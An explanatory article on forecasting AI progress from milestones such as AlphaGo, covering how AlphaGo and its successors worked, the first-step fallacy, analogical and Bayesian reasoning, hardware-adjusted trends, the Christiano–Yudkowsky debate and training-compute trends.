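# Forecasting AI progress from past milestones such as AlphaGo: when it works and when it misleads

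## AlphaGo and the forecasts people drew from it

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often start from a milestone, a publicly recognised achievement by an AI system. For example, a program beats a champion at some game years before most people expected, and commentators infer that a harder problem, called the target problem, will also be solved earlier than expected. This is a form of analogical extrapolation, in which the forecaster estimates a date for the target problem from how soon a similar milestone arrived.

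The best-known milestone of this kind came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, won four of five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but before AlphaGo no program had beaten a Go professional without a handicap, and many researchers expected that to take about another ten years.

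Some people took the match as a sign that solutions to hard scientific problems, and eventually artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities), were closer than they had seemed. Others replied that skill at a board game is weak evidence about anything else. The disagreement depends partly on how AlphaGo worked, because using Go to forecast progress on another problem usually assumes that something in the method will carry over.

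### How AlphaGo and its successors worked

Go is hard for a computer mainly because so many different games are possible. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. Raising the number of moves per position to the power of the game's length gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games of Go and 10¹²³ of chess, too many for any computer to examine. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes two ways to reduce the search. A program can consider fewer moves in each position, or it can stop looking ahead at some point and estimate who is winning. Chess programs had long relied on such estimates, but researchers believed that Go was too complex for this approach.

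AlphaGo used neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numerical weights, for both jobs. DeepMind trained them in stages. A policy network first learned to propose moves by predicting the moves strong human players had made in 30 million positions from an online Go server. It matched the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best system from another group. The team then improved a copy of this network through self-play, in which it played against earlier versions of itself. The reward signal, which is the score that training is meant to raise, was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead.

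The last component was a value network, which predicts the winner from a given position. Training it on complete human games worked badly. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. The team solved this by generating 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play.

During a match, these networks guided a procedure that researchers call Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds up a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations, each of which goes through four steps:

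1. Starting from the current position, follow the moves that score highest on the sum of two quantities: their average result so far and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability that the policy network gave the move and N is the number of earlier visits to it. This favours promising moves that the search has neglected.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, add the new position and run the policy network on it to get probabilities for the next moves.
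3. Judge the new position twice, once with the value network and once by playing quickly to the end of the game, and average the two verdicts.
4. Carry the result back up the tree, updating the average for every move along the way.

The program then plays the move its search visited most often. Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its 2015 match against the European champion, Fan Hui, than the chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov. They attribute this to AlphaGo choosing positions better and judging them more precisely.

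Comparisons between programs usually use the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which the gap between two players determines their expected scores. With a gap of *d* points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a gap of 230 points means a 79% chance of winning. AlphaGo running on one machine won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A larger version spread over many machines won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, a gap of about 210 points. The larger version also beat Fan Hui 5–0, which Silver and colleagues described as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away".

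AlphaGo's training began with games played by humans. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind (2017) announced in October 2017, used no human games. It started with random moves and the rules of Go, and after three days of self-play it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Axios's *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who said the result suggested that systems trained by reward can do much better than systems that rely on human expertise.

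Two months later came AlphaZero, a more general version of the same algorithm. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied it to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. A single network takes a position and produces both a list of move probabilities, **p**, and an expected result, *v*. Tree search, guided by the network, then produces a better list of move probabilities, **π**, and the finished game supplies the true result, *z*. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the quantity

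*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second penalises differences between the moves the network proposes and those found by the search, and the third, scaled by a constant *c*, penalises large weights. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to train on.

Training on several thousand of Google's specialised chips, AlphaZero took four hours to overtake the champion chess program Stockfish, under two to overtake the champion shogi program Elmo, and eight to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. In 100-game matches, it won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72, beat Elmo by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws, and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 wins to 40. DeepMind used the same algorithm and settings for all three games but trained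 a separate instance for each, so no skill transferred from one game to another.

### The inference and two opposed uses of it

The forecast that people draw from AlphaGo has roughly this form:

1. Experts thought that computers were about a decade away from beating top Go players.
2. AlphaGo beat them anyway, in 2015 and 2016.
3. The target problem resembles Go.
4. Therefore the target problem will probably also fall sooner than experts now think.

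Silver and colleagues drew a mild version of this conclusion before the match with Lee. They ended their paper by expressing hope for human-level performance in other "seemingly intractable" domains. They had a precedent in Monte Carlo tree search, the previous breakthrough in computer Go, which researchers had gone on to use in planning and scheduling. The first two premises are matters of history, though one can question how far AlphaGo ran ahead of earlier progress. A reader who grants both still has to judge the third.

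Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, accepts the extrapolation from AlphaGo for a wide range of problems. In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the tenth anniversary of the match, Hassabis (2026) recalls knowing at the moment of victory that the technology was ready for scientific problems. He then traces a path from Go through protein folding and olympiad mathematics to AGI, which he describes as "on the horizon".

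The links in that line vary in strength. AlphaProof, which proves formal mathematical statements, reuses AlphaZero's learning and search algorithms, and Hassabis calls it the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. The link to protein folding is looser and rests on a likeness between the huge number of possible Go positions and the complexity of the physical world. Hassabis expects AlphaGo's search and planning to be one ingredient of AGI, alongside the world models of Google's general system Gemini and the use of specialised tools. He also concedes that true invention would require a system to create a game as deep as Go, not just find a new strategy within it. In places he claims more than the record supports. He credits AlphaZero with mastering any two-player game in which both sides see the whole position, but the 2017 paper covers only three such games. Because he is looking back,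 his list contains problems that DeepMind went on to solve, which makes it a poor sample for judging how often such forecasts come true.

Long before AlphaGo, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, coined the term "first-step fallacy" for treating early success as evidence that the same path leads all the way to the goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the idea famous. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed AI area by area and found that in each a dramatic early success was followed by unexpected difficulty. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. By October 1960 the chess program he had helped to write was losing to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Another researcher, Herbert Gelernter, built a program that proved simple theorems in geometry, and on the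 strength of it wrongly forecast that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. In machine translation, mechanical dictionaries came quickly, but five US government agencies then spent about $16 million on research without getting good translations. Dreyfus quoted Bar-Hillel's diagnosis that the many problems researchers had solved at the start were "just the simplest ones".

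In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes that commentators hailed Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and the language model GPT-3 in turn as first steps towards general intelligence. She repeats the response of the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother, who likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell also objects to DeepMind's description of Go as one of the most challenging of domains, because it is challenging mainly for people. She cites the psychologist Gary Marcus's example of charades, a party game that is easy for people but was far beyond any machine in 2021.

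Sceptics made forecasts too, and Dreyfus's record is mixed. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 2*, judge his 1965 paper remarkably accurate about the following years, and for the right reasons, such as the trouble that computers would have with ambiguous language. Its mistake was to treat present difficulties as permanent limits. Dreyfus suggested that a boundary might be near, and argued that two of the four kinds of intelligent activity would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". Ordinary digital computers went on to win at chess, Go and *Jeopardy!*, and to translate. Dreyfus also argued that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert (1968) mocked this claim in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, and robots have since refuted it. Simon's chess forecast, by contrast, did come true,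 but thirty years after its deadline. Mitchell's paper has aged in a similar way to Dreyfus's. It lists carrying on a conversation among the hardest things for machines, and language models now do this routinely.

The first-step fallacy is a real error, but knowing about it isn't enough to identify which first steps won't lead to the goal. The monkey comparison is persuasive because readers already know that climbing trees involves nothing a moon rocket needs. When nobody has solved the target problem, the forecaster has to work out whether the first step involves anything the solution will need.

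### What makes an analogy strong

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the basic form of an argument from analogy. A source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. Features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target make up the neutral analogy. In a forecast from AlphaGo, Go is the source, and the further feature is that AI mastered it earlier than experts expected.

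Counting similarities and subtracting differences does not work as a way to judge an analogy. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is frozen today, like the lakes, but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Counting would therefore make present-day Mars the better candidate, even though the extra similarity weakens the case because cold makes life less likely.

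The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed two conditions that deal with such examples. The known similarities must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the target must not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the source. For instance, physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. When they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy failed by Hesse's standard, because conservation is central to how fluids behave. Bartha thinks Hesse's conditions are on the right track but too strict. They would exclude analogies in mathematics, which has no causal relations, and Benjamin Franklin's correct guess that metal points would attract lightning. Franklin knew of no mechanism and relied on a long list of properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity. Bartha instead requires a clear connection, in the source, between the shared features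 and the further one, and no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target.

Which features are critical depends on the argument, as the step from Go to chess shows. Silver and colleagues list several ways chess suits their network less well than Go: the rules depend on where a piece stands, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and games can end in a draw. These differences belong to the negative analogy, but they did not stop AlphaZero. Both games still had exact rules and a definite result, so the program could play itself millions of times and learn from the outcomes. A forecaster who had asked what made self-play work would have given those shared features more weight than the differences.

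The causal condition is harder to meet in forecasting than it looks, because the feature to carry over is that AI mastered Go *earlier than expected*. That depends on what experts expected as well as on the method. Experts may have underrated neural networks in general, in which case they may be underrating them on the target problem too, or they may have misjudged something peculiar to Go. Even a target problem that closely resembles Go gives no reason to expect a surprise if experts have already corrected their estimates for it.

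Bartha also distinguishes between analogies that show an idea is worth taking seriously and stronger ones that raise the idea's probability by some amount. DeepMind needed only the weaker kind in 2016 to justify trying its methods on proteins, but someone who puts a date on AGI because of AlphaGo needs the stronger kind.

### How far one success should move a forecast

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be used to quantify this. The odds on a hypothesis after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it is unclear whether anyone can reduce a whole analogical argument to a single piece of evidence. A milestone is easier to handle because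 it either happens by a certain date or does not.

Suppose a forecaster in 2010 thinks there is a 10% chance that AI in general is progressing fast and a 90% chance that it is progressing slowly. The forecaster gives a program a 60% chance of beating a Go champion by 2016 if progress is fast, and a 40% chance if it is slow. If a program then wins, the likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. The prior odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9, so the probability of fast progress rises to 1.5/10.5, or about 14%, an increase of about four percentage points. The win would have to be nine times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress to raise the probability to 50%.

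Zvi Mowshowitz's *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models* (2017) offers a reason the ratio might be so low. Mowshowitz was replying to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that no clear alarm will sound before AGI arrives. Mowshowitz agreed, but argued that people can reasonably leave their long-range forecasts almost unchanged after a new success. On many views of AI, a success is better evidence about how hard that problem was than about how fast the field is moving. Go and two-player poker turned out to be easier than people had believed, and the natural lesson is that other well-defined contests with compact positions and very many possible moves are easier too.

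The earlier example can be extended to show how this works. Let the forecaster be undecided, at 50%, about whether problems of Go's type are easier for machines than experts believe, and let the chance of a win by 2016 depend on both questions:

| | Problems like Go are easier than believed | Problems like Go are as hard as believed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress in AI generally | 90% | 30% |
| Slow progress in AI generally | 70% | 10% |

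Averaging across each row gives the same 60% and 40% as before, so the probability of fast progress again rises from 10% to 14%. The probability that problems like Go are easier than believed rises much more, from 50% to 86%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a forecast depends so much on the choice of target problem. A forecast about chess or shogi can use the large update, but a forecast about a household robot can use little more than the small one. Mowshowitz's example of something still more than two years off was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them.

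Readers of the post objected to this reasoning. One called it a "fully general counterargument", since a sceptic can respond to every success by declaring that the problem must have been easy. The same reader pointed out that a forecaster who ignores successes but counts disappointments as evidence of slow progress is breaking the rules of probability. In the example, 2016 passing without a win would have lowered the probability of fast progress from 10% to about 7%. The possible rise after a win and the possible fall without one must cancel out exactly when each is weighted by its chance of happening. Anyone who would have counted a failure at Go as evidence of slow progress must therefore count the success as at least some evidence of fast progress.

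Small updates also add up. Five independent surprises, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together raise a probability of 10% to about 46%, and by then it would be hard to maintain that each task was just easy. But this calculation holds only if the surprises are independent. AlphaZero's wins at chess and shogi came from the same laboratory and nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero's at Go, so a forecaster who had already learned that self-play works on board games should have found them much less surprising.

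## How far AlphaGo departed from the earlier trend

A program can beat expectations because its whole field is moving faster, or because one laboratory has spent far more on one problem than anyone had before. Faster progress across the field would mean that many other problems are solved sooner, whereas heavy spending on Go helps with another problem only if someone spends as heavily on it. Forecasters can tell these cases apart by comparing a milestone with an effort-adjusted trend, which is the rate of progress after allowing for changes in hardware, staff and money. If a program arrives five years early and its extra computers account for three of those years, only the other two are evidence of better methods.

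### Forecasts about Go before 2016

Forecasts for computer Go had long been pessimistic. Two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the *New York Times* warned that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go, as Wei recalls in *Notch one more for computers*. The best-known later forecast came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs of its day. Crazy Stone had already beaten professionals with a four-stone head start when Coulom told *Wired* in 2014 that a machine might win without one in maybe ten years. He added that he did not like to make predictions.

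Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought computers were at least a decade away from beating a professional Go player, and cited three works, two of them from 2000 and 2002. A 2002 prediction that this would take at least another decade would have been correct, since AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in 2015.

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (February 2016), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage disputed that the win had surprised experts in general. He published the essay after the match with Fan Hui and before the one with Lee Sedol. He knew of no rigorous survey of opinion on computer Go, and thought that people who called the win a decade early were relying on a few hand-picked experts. He and others had said publicly, well before the news, that Coulom was too pessimistic. About a year earlier, he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker,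 how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. Game-AI specialists at a gathering around the same time generally thought that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake the best humans in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Progress then slowed, so Yamashita would probably have given a later date if he had repeated this in early 2015. Brundage doubted that the new date would have been ten or more years away.

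Brundage's evidence is informal, and he collected it after the result was known. Still, it weakens the first premise of the usual inference from AlphaGo, which is that experts thought the win was about a decade away. Some did, but others expected it within five years, and the one extrapolation from measured strength was closer to the actual date than Coulom's guess.

### What the hardware contributed

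AlphaGo also ran on far more hardware than its predecessors. Its largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks quickly. Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, and the only one he was sure used GPUs was Facebook's darkfmcts3. In his view, comparing the largest AlphaGo with Crazy Stone meant comparing the work of a large team with a huge cluster to that of a small team with a modest one.

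Silver and colleagues published ratings that make it possible to separate some of these effects:

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen | 8 | 0 | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone (2015 version) | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
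| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The version of AlphaGo with 176 GPUs was 1,211 points stronger than Crazy Stone. With a single GPU, AlphaGo was about 250 points stronger. Adding seven more GPUs gained another 709 points, and spreading the program over many machines gained the last 250. This breakdown is approximate because the team gave some versions five seconds per move and others two.

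Brundage focused on the single-GPU version of AlphaGo. Its lead of 252 points over Crazy Stone corresponds to an expected score of 81%, or slightly more than one amateur rank. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly improved with neural networks, had briefly gained about that much in January 2016. Facebook's program had improved by two or three ranks within a few months. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was probably an improvement over earlier programs on equal hardware, but a much smaller one than the headline comparison suggested.

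The same ratings suggest that he judged the new methods too harshly. Going from one GPU to two raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, which put it more than 800 points ahead of Crazy Stone on a machine that a small research group could have afforded. The one-GPU version was probably weak because 40 parallel search processes shared a single chip. Facebook's program had up to 64 GPUs and still ranked below Crazy Stone on the online server where both played. Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo on one machine without either of its neural networks, and its rating fell from 2,890 to 1,457, well below Crazy Stone's. That comparison is also imperfect, because the GPUs were idle without the networks.

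Beyond one machine, extra hardware brought steeply diminishing returns. Going from 8 GPUs to 280, along with 40 times as many CPUs, added only 278 points to AlphaGo's rating. But the extra hardware still mattered for the milestone. Fan Hui was rated 2,908, so the single-machine version would have had an expected score of 47% against him, compared with 79% for the version with 176 GPUs. Fan lost the formal match 5–0 but won two of five informal games played with less time per move. Without the cluster, the milestone might have had to wait for a better version of the program.

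Brundage made similar allowances for staff and data. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, including researchers with long experience of computer Go, whereas one or two people had built Facebook's program. He compared the effort to Deep Blue and Watson, and argued that progress by a large expert team is less surprising than someone solving Go simply by applying a general-purpose algorithm. He also wondered how much AlphaGo depended on its large collection of human games, and said that success through self-play alone would impress him more. AlphaGo Zero succeeded that way the following year, so the allowance for human data no longer applies to the later programs.

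Before the match with Lee, Brundage forecast AlphaGo's strength from the relation between hardware and strength. He extended the curve from two seconds of thinking per move to the equivalent of about five minutes, and found that extra computation alone might bring AlphaGo to Lee's level, a rating of around 3,500. Adding in DeepMind's improvements to the program since October, he gave it a very good chance of winning. His model was cruder than one DeepMind could have built with its own information, but he correctly favored AlphaGo when many people still expected Lee to win.

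The case for adjusting for computing power also applies to Atari games. At the start of 2017, Brundage predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI system's median score across a set of these games would be between 300% and 500% of a professional game tester's. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he marked this as correct because Ape-X had reached 434%. But Ape-X used much more computing power than earlier systems. The best result he knew of with resources like those of 2016 was 223%, so his forecast would have been wrong if computing power had been held fixed.

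### The lead in years

A rating gap is easier to interpret when converted into years of normal progress. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried this in a September 2021 written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, published with comments from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Yudkowsky expected AI to advance in sudden jumps and thought AlphaGo supported that view, while Christiano thought people had exaggerated the size of the jump. Christiano added that DeepMind's ability to find one expert with a very bad forecast should not count for much (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, 2021).

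Christiano first measured progress in stones, a traditional unit of Go strength based on the number of free moves that would even up a game. Programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. By 2012 they had reached the fourth or fifth amateur dan, a strong amateur rank. About four years later, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to more computation during play. By this measure, AlphaGo was roughly on trend. The best humans were only another stone or two ahead, so beating them was not a big break from the trend either.

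Christiano estimated, however, that the successors to that first version had gained about eight more stones, which put DeepMind five or six years ahead of the trend after adjusting for hardware.

Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in handicaps. He asked what the history of chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps, and suggested Elo ratings as the obvious choice. He worried that people looking back at a surprising event could search for a measure that made it seem predictable. Going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years seemed to him a huge leap. He also questioned whether the earlier programs had played at 5-dan strength in general or only under narrow conditions such as fast games.

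Christiano replied that he had been using "stone" to mean a fixed difference in Elo, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before anyone knew about AlphaGo. He then redid the calculation in Elo:

1. Before AlphaGo, programs gained about 200 points a year.
2. DeepMind's ratings put AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. (Christiano's figure comes from the paper on AlphaGo Zero.)
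3. At the old rate, a gain of 3,200 points would have taken 3,200/200 = 16 years.
4. It actually took about five, so the program was about 11 years ahead of schedule.
5. Better hardware during play accounted for at least two of those years. Ratings based on self-play also tend to exaggerate differences between the strongest programs. These deductions suggested a lead of seven to nine years.

In a later addition, Christiano wrote that his best guess was probably ten years, and agreed that this was a lot more than five. He did not break down the change, so the ten is a judgement informed by the arithmetic. He also admitted that he had understated how much of the gap came from reaching Lee Sedol's level. Still, he had answered two questions that people often confuse. DeepMind beat the best humans only slightly early, but within two years it had a program about a decade ahead of the old trend.

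The estimate of AlphaGo's lead depends as much on the starting point as on the unit. Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo against the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, and their gap of 1,211 points amounts to six years of progress at Christiano's rate, or nearly five for AlphaGo on one machine. Christiano first calculated almost no lead because he started from 2012 and assumed that programs should have gained a stone every year since, but progress had slowed. Some of AlphaGo's apparent leap was therefore a return to the long-run trend after a few slow years. A forecaster who looked only at recent progress would have been much more surprised than one who looked at the whole period since 1980, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's worry about choosing measures in hindsight.

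Even a ten-year lead could partly reflect engineering effort and training computation rather than better methods. Christiano deducted for the computation used while playing, but made no separate deduction for the engineers or for the computation used in training. He thought DeepMind gained much of its lead because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go". The first AlphaGo had taken much more engineering than any earlier Go program, so he did not find it strange that even a prototype could win. On this view, large jumps are common where few people have been working, and become rarer as a technology grows more valuable and attracts more money.

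Chess could have tested whether low investment explained the jump in Go, since programmers had worked much harder on chess. If neural networks had produced an equally large jump there, low investment would be a poor explanation. Christiano asked Yudkowsky to predict the shape of the chess curve. Yudkowsky guessed that it would rise slightly with Deep Blue, level off, and rise again with DeepMind's programs, but said he had no strong opinion. He pointed out that DeepMind had wanted a simpler and more general program, not the highest possible chess strength. Christiano's list of chess ratings could not settle the question because it ended with the first neural-network versions, before programmers had refined them.

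Their remaining disagreement was about which past cases resemble the problem being forecast. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs can always find industries and measures that fit. He offered the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane as inventions that broke with what came before. Christiano answered that he had looked at every example he could find, and that the first aeroplane needed years of improvement before it had much effect. By then aviation was an industry and progress was steadier. If he is right, AlphaGo is a better guide to neglected problems than to those on which large companies already spend billions. But his argument rests on a general pattern in technology, and Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to be an exception.

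### Thirty years to cross the human range

The record of Go programs before AlphaGo also helps show how sudden its win was. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, traces that record. The first Go program dates from 1968, and by 1987 programs were playing better than human beginners. The early figures are partly informed guesses, because programs seldom entered human tournaments and therefore lacked official ratings.

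Grace dates superhuman play to 2017. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May of that year, but a short match cannot show that a program is stronger overall. In October, DeepMind's newer version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke. Grace reasons that the newer version would win most of its games against Ke unless the older one was far weaker than the match suggested. Programs therefore took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, after taking less than 19 to get from the first attempt to beginner level.

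Go programs improved gradually over a long period, but AI seemed to go from hopeless at the game to unbeatable almost overnight. Most of the progress took place at amateur levels of play, where the public had no reason to notice it. News coverage concentrated on a single threshold near the top of the range, which made a steady trend look sudden.

How sudden a milestone looks depends partly on how much computers have improved by the time someone makes a serious attempt at the problem. Brundage noted that hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. He suggested that a team starting the same project 10 or 20 years later might have gone from amateur to superhuman level in a single step, while a team starting 10 or 20 years earlier could not have done it at all with these algorithms.

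### A trend line that ended at AlphaGo Zero

People also forecast AI progress from the computing power used to train DeepMind's Go programs. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated how much computation had gone into training well-known AI systems since 2012. It used a unit called the petaflop/s-day, which is a million billion operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, used about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, which used the most computation of the systems compared, took about 300,000 times as much. OpenAI calculated that the computation in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year.

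This growth came partly from better chips, but mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit it, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated when the growth in computation would become unaffordable. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at roughly $10 million, including preliminary experiments. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the computation used in the largest experiments grows tenfold in 0.97 years. The price of computation had been falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, offsetting only a small part of that growth. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

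Carey then set two limits on spending for a single experiment. The first was the research budgets of the largest technology companies, around $20 billion a year. If spending kept growing at the same rate, one experiment would cost that much in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The second was 1% of national output, which the US government might spend as it had at the peak of the Manhattan Project. Spending would reach that limit, about $200 billion, in five or six years. Much cheaper specialised chips could add three or four years, so Carey gave an overall range of 3.5 to 10 years. His formula contains a small error, but correcting it brings his dates forward by less than a year.

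The same trend could support opposite conclusions about AI. Carey calculated that it would take only about 3.5 years to reach a middling estimate of the computation needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. But he also showed that the growth could not last much longer than that. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts how its author first took OpenAI's graph as a sign that powerful AI was closer than people thought, then found that others had read it the opposite way.

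Carey also proposed a test that extrapolates directly from the milestone. He asked whether AGI was as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero had been to AlexNet. Anyone who thought AGI was further off than that should expect it to be more than six years away. The comparison is easy to understand, but it assumes that progress over the next six years will match that of the previous six, and that AlphaGo Zero fairly represented the state of the field.

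Later data gave reason to doubt OpenAI's estimate of how fast training computation was growing. Using around ten times as much data as OpenAI, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that training computation had doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after that. Epoch AI's summary of the results concludes that many forecasts based on OpenAI's figure had assumed growth about twice as fast as it really was.

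AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, the version just before it, used far more computation than other systems of their time. AlphaGo Zero makes growth look faster when it comes at the end of a series, as in OpenAI's graph, but slower when it comes near the start, because growth is then measured from a higher starting point. Sevilla and colleagues tested the second effect and found that, with the two Go programs included, the computation used by record-setting systems after 2015 appeared to double only about once a year.

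Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* therefore excludes both programs from its estimate of the recent trend. It finds that growth slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, with a 90% range of 3.6 to 4.9, but warns that this result depends on where one places the break in the trend and which systems one counts. At 4.2-fold a year, computation grows about 1,300-fold in five years, compared with 100,000-fold at OpenAI's tenfold annual rate.

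Training costs also rose more slowly than Carey had expected. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a doubling time of eight months for the largest models, compared with the four or five months that Carey's figures imply. Starting from $10 million in 2018, a cost that doubles every eight months takes more than seven years to reach $20 billion, rather than 3.5 to 4.5. Because AlphaGo Zero was unusually expensive for its time, a typical leading system would have started below $10 million and taken even longer. Carey was right that OpenAI's trend could not last, but slower growth gave companies more time before they reached the limits he had calculated.

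In a later study of algorithmic efficiency, OpenAI observed that researchers often need a great deal of computation to achieve something for the first time, and then find ways to repeat it with much less. Its own program for the video game Dota 2 had beaten the world champions, and a second version surpassed it with a fifth of the training computation. The first system to reach a milestone is therefore likely to use a lot of computation for its time, and a trend line drawn through it will tend to overstate how much the field as a whole is using.

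The most influential result of 2017 did not come from that year's largest training run. OpenAI's appendix lists some important work that needed little computation, including *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the network design behind later language models. Training the system in that paper took about 0.09 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 by Carey's figure, roughly 20,000 times as much.

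## Which features of Go let the method work, and which later problems share them

Before expecting AlphaGo's lead over the earlier trend in Go to carry over to another problem, a forecaster needs to know which features of Go the method relied on and whether the new problem shares them. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, listed most of these features in a 2017 essay, *AlphaGo, in context*. He compared Go with an Amazon contest in which robots pick goods off shelves, and concluded that almost none of the assumptions AlphaGo depended on held for the contest.

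### What Go gave a learning program

Go suited AlphaGo in seven ways:

- The rules are exact and a move always has the same effect, so a program can work out where any sequence of moves leads.
- Both players see the whole board. A program can choose its move from the position in front of it, without guessing at hidden facts.
- Moves are discrete. A player has at most 361 points to choose from, so the search can try the same move many times and keep an average of how well it does.
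- Anyone who knows the rules can build a perfect simulator, and a fast one. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo's quick playouts ran at about 1,000 a second on each processor thread. AlphaZero later played 21 million training games of Go in 34 hours.
- Games are short. After about 150 moves the program learns whether it won, so it can play a great many games and has few moves to credit or blame for each result.
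- The result is unambiguous, at least under rules written for computers. Human players finish a game by agreeing on who controls which areas. Go programs use a system called Tromp–Taylor scoring, which settles the matter by counting.
- Strong players had left records. AlphaGo's first training data came from 160,000 games on an online server.

Later programs worked without some of these advantages. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. AlphaGo had used the symmetry of the board to turn each recorded position into eight by rotating and reflecting it, but AlphaZero did not, because chess and shogi are not symmetrical. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, did not need the rules for its search, because it learned its own model of how each game worked. But all these programs still needed a huge number of attempts that each took few resources and had a score that a computer could calculate.

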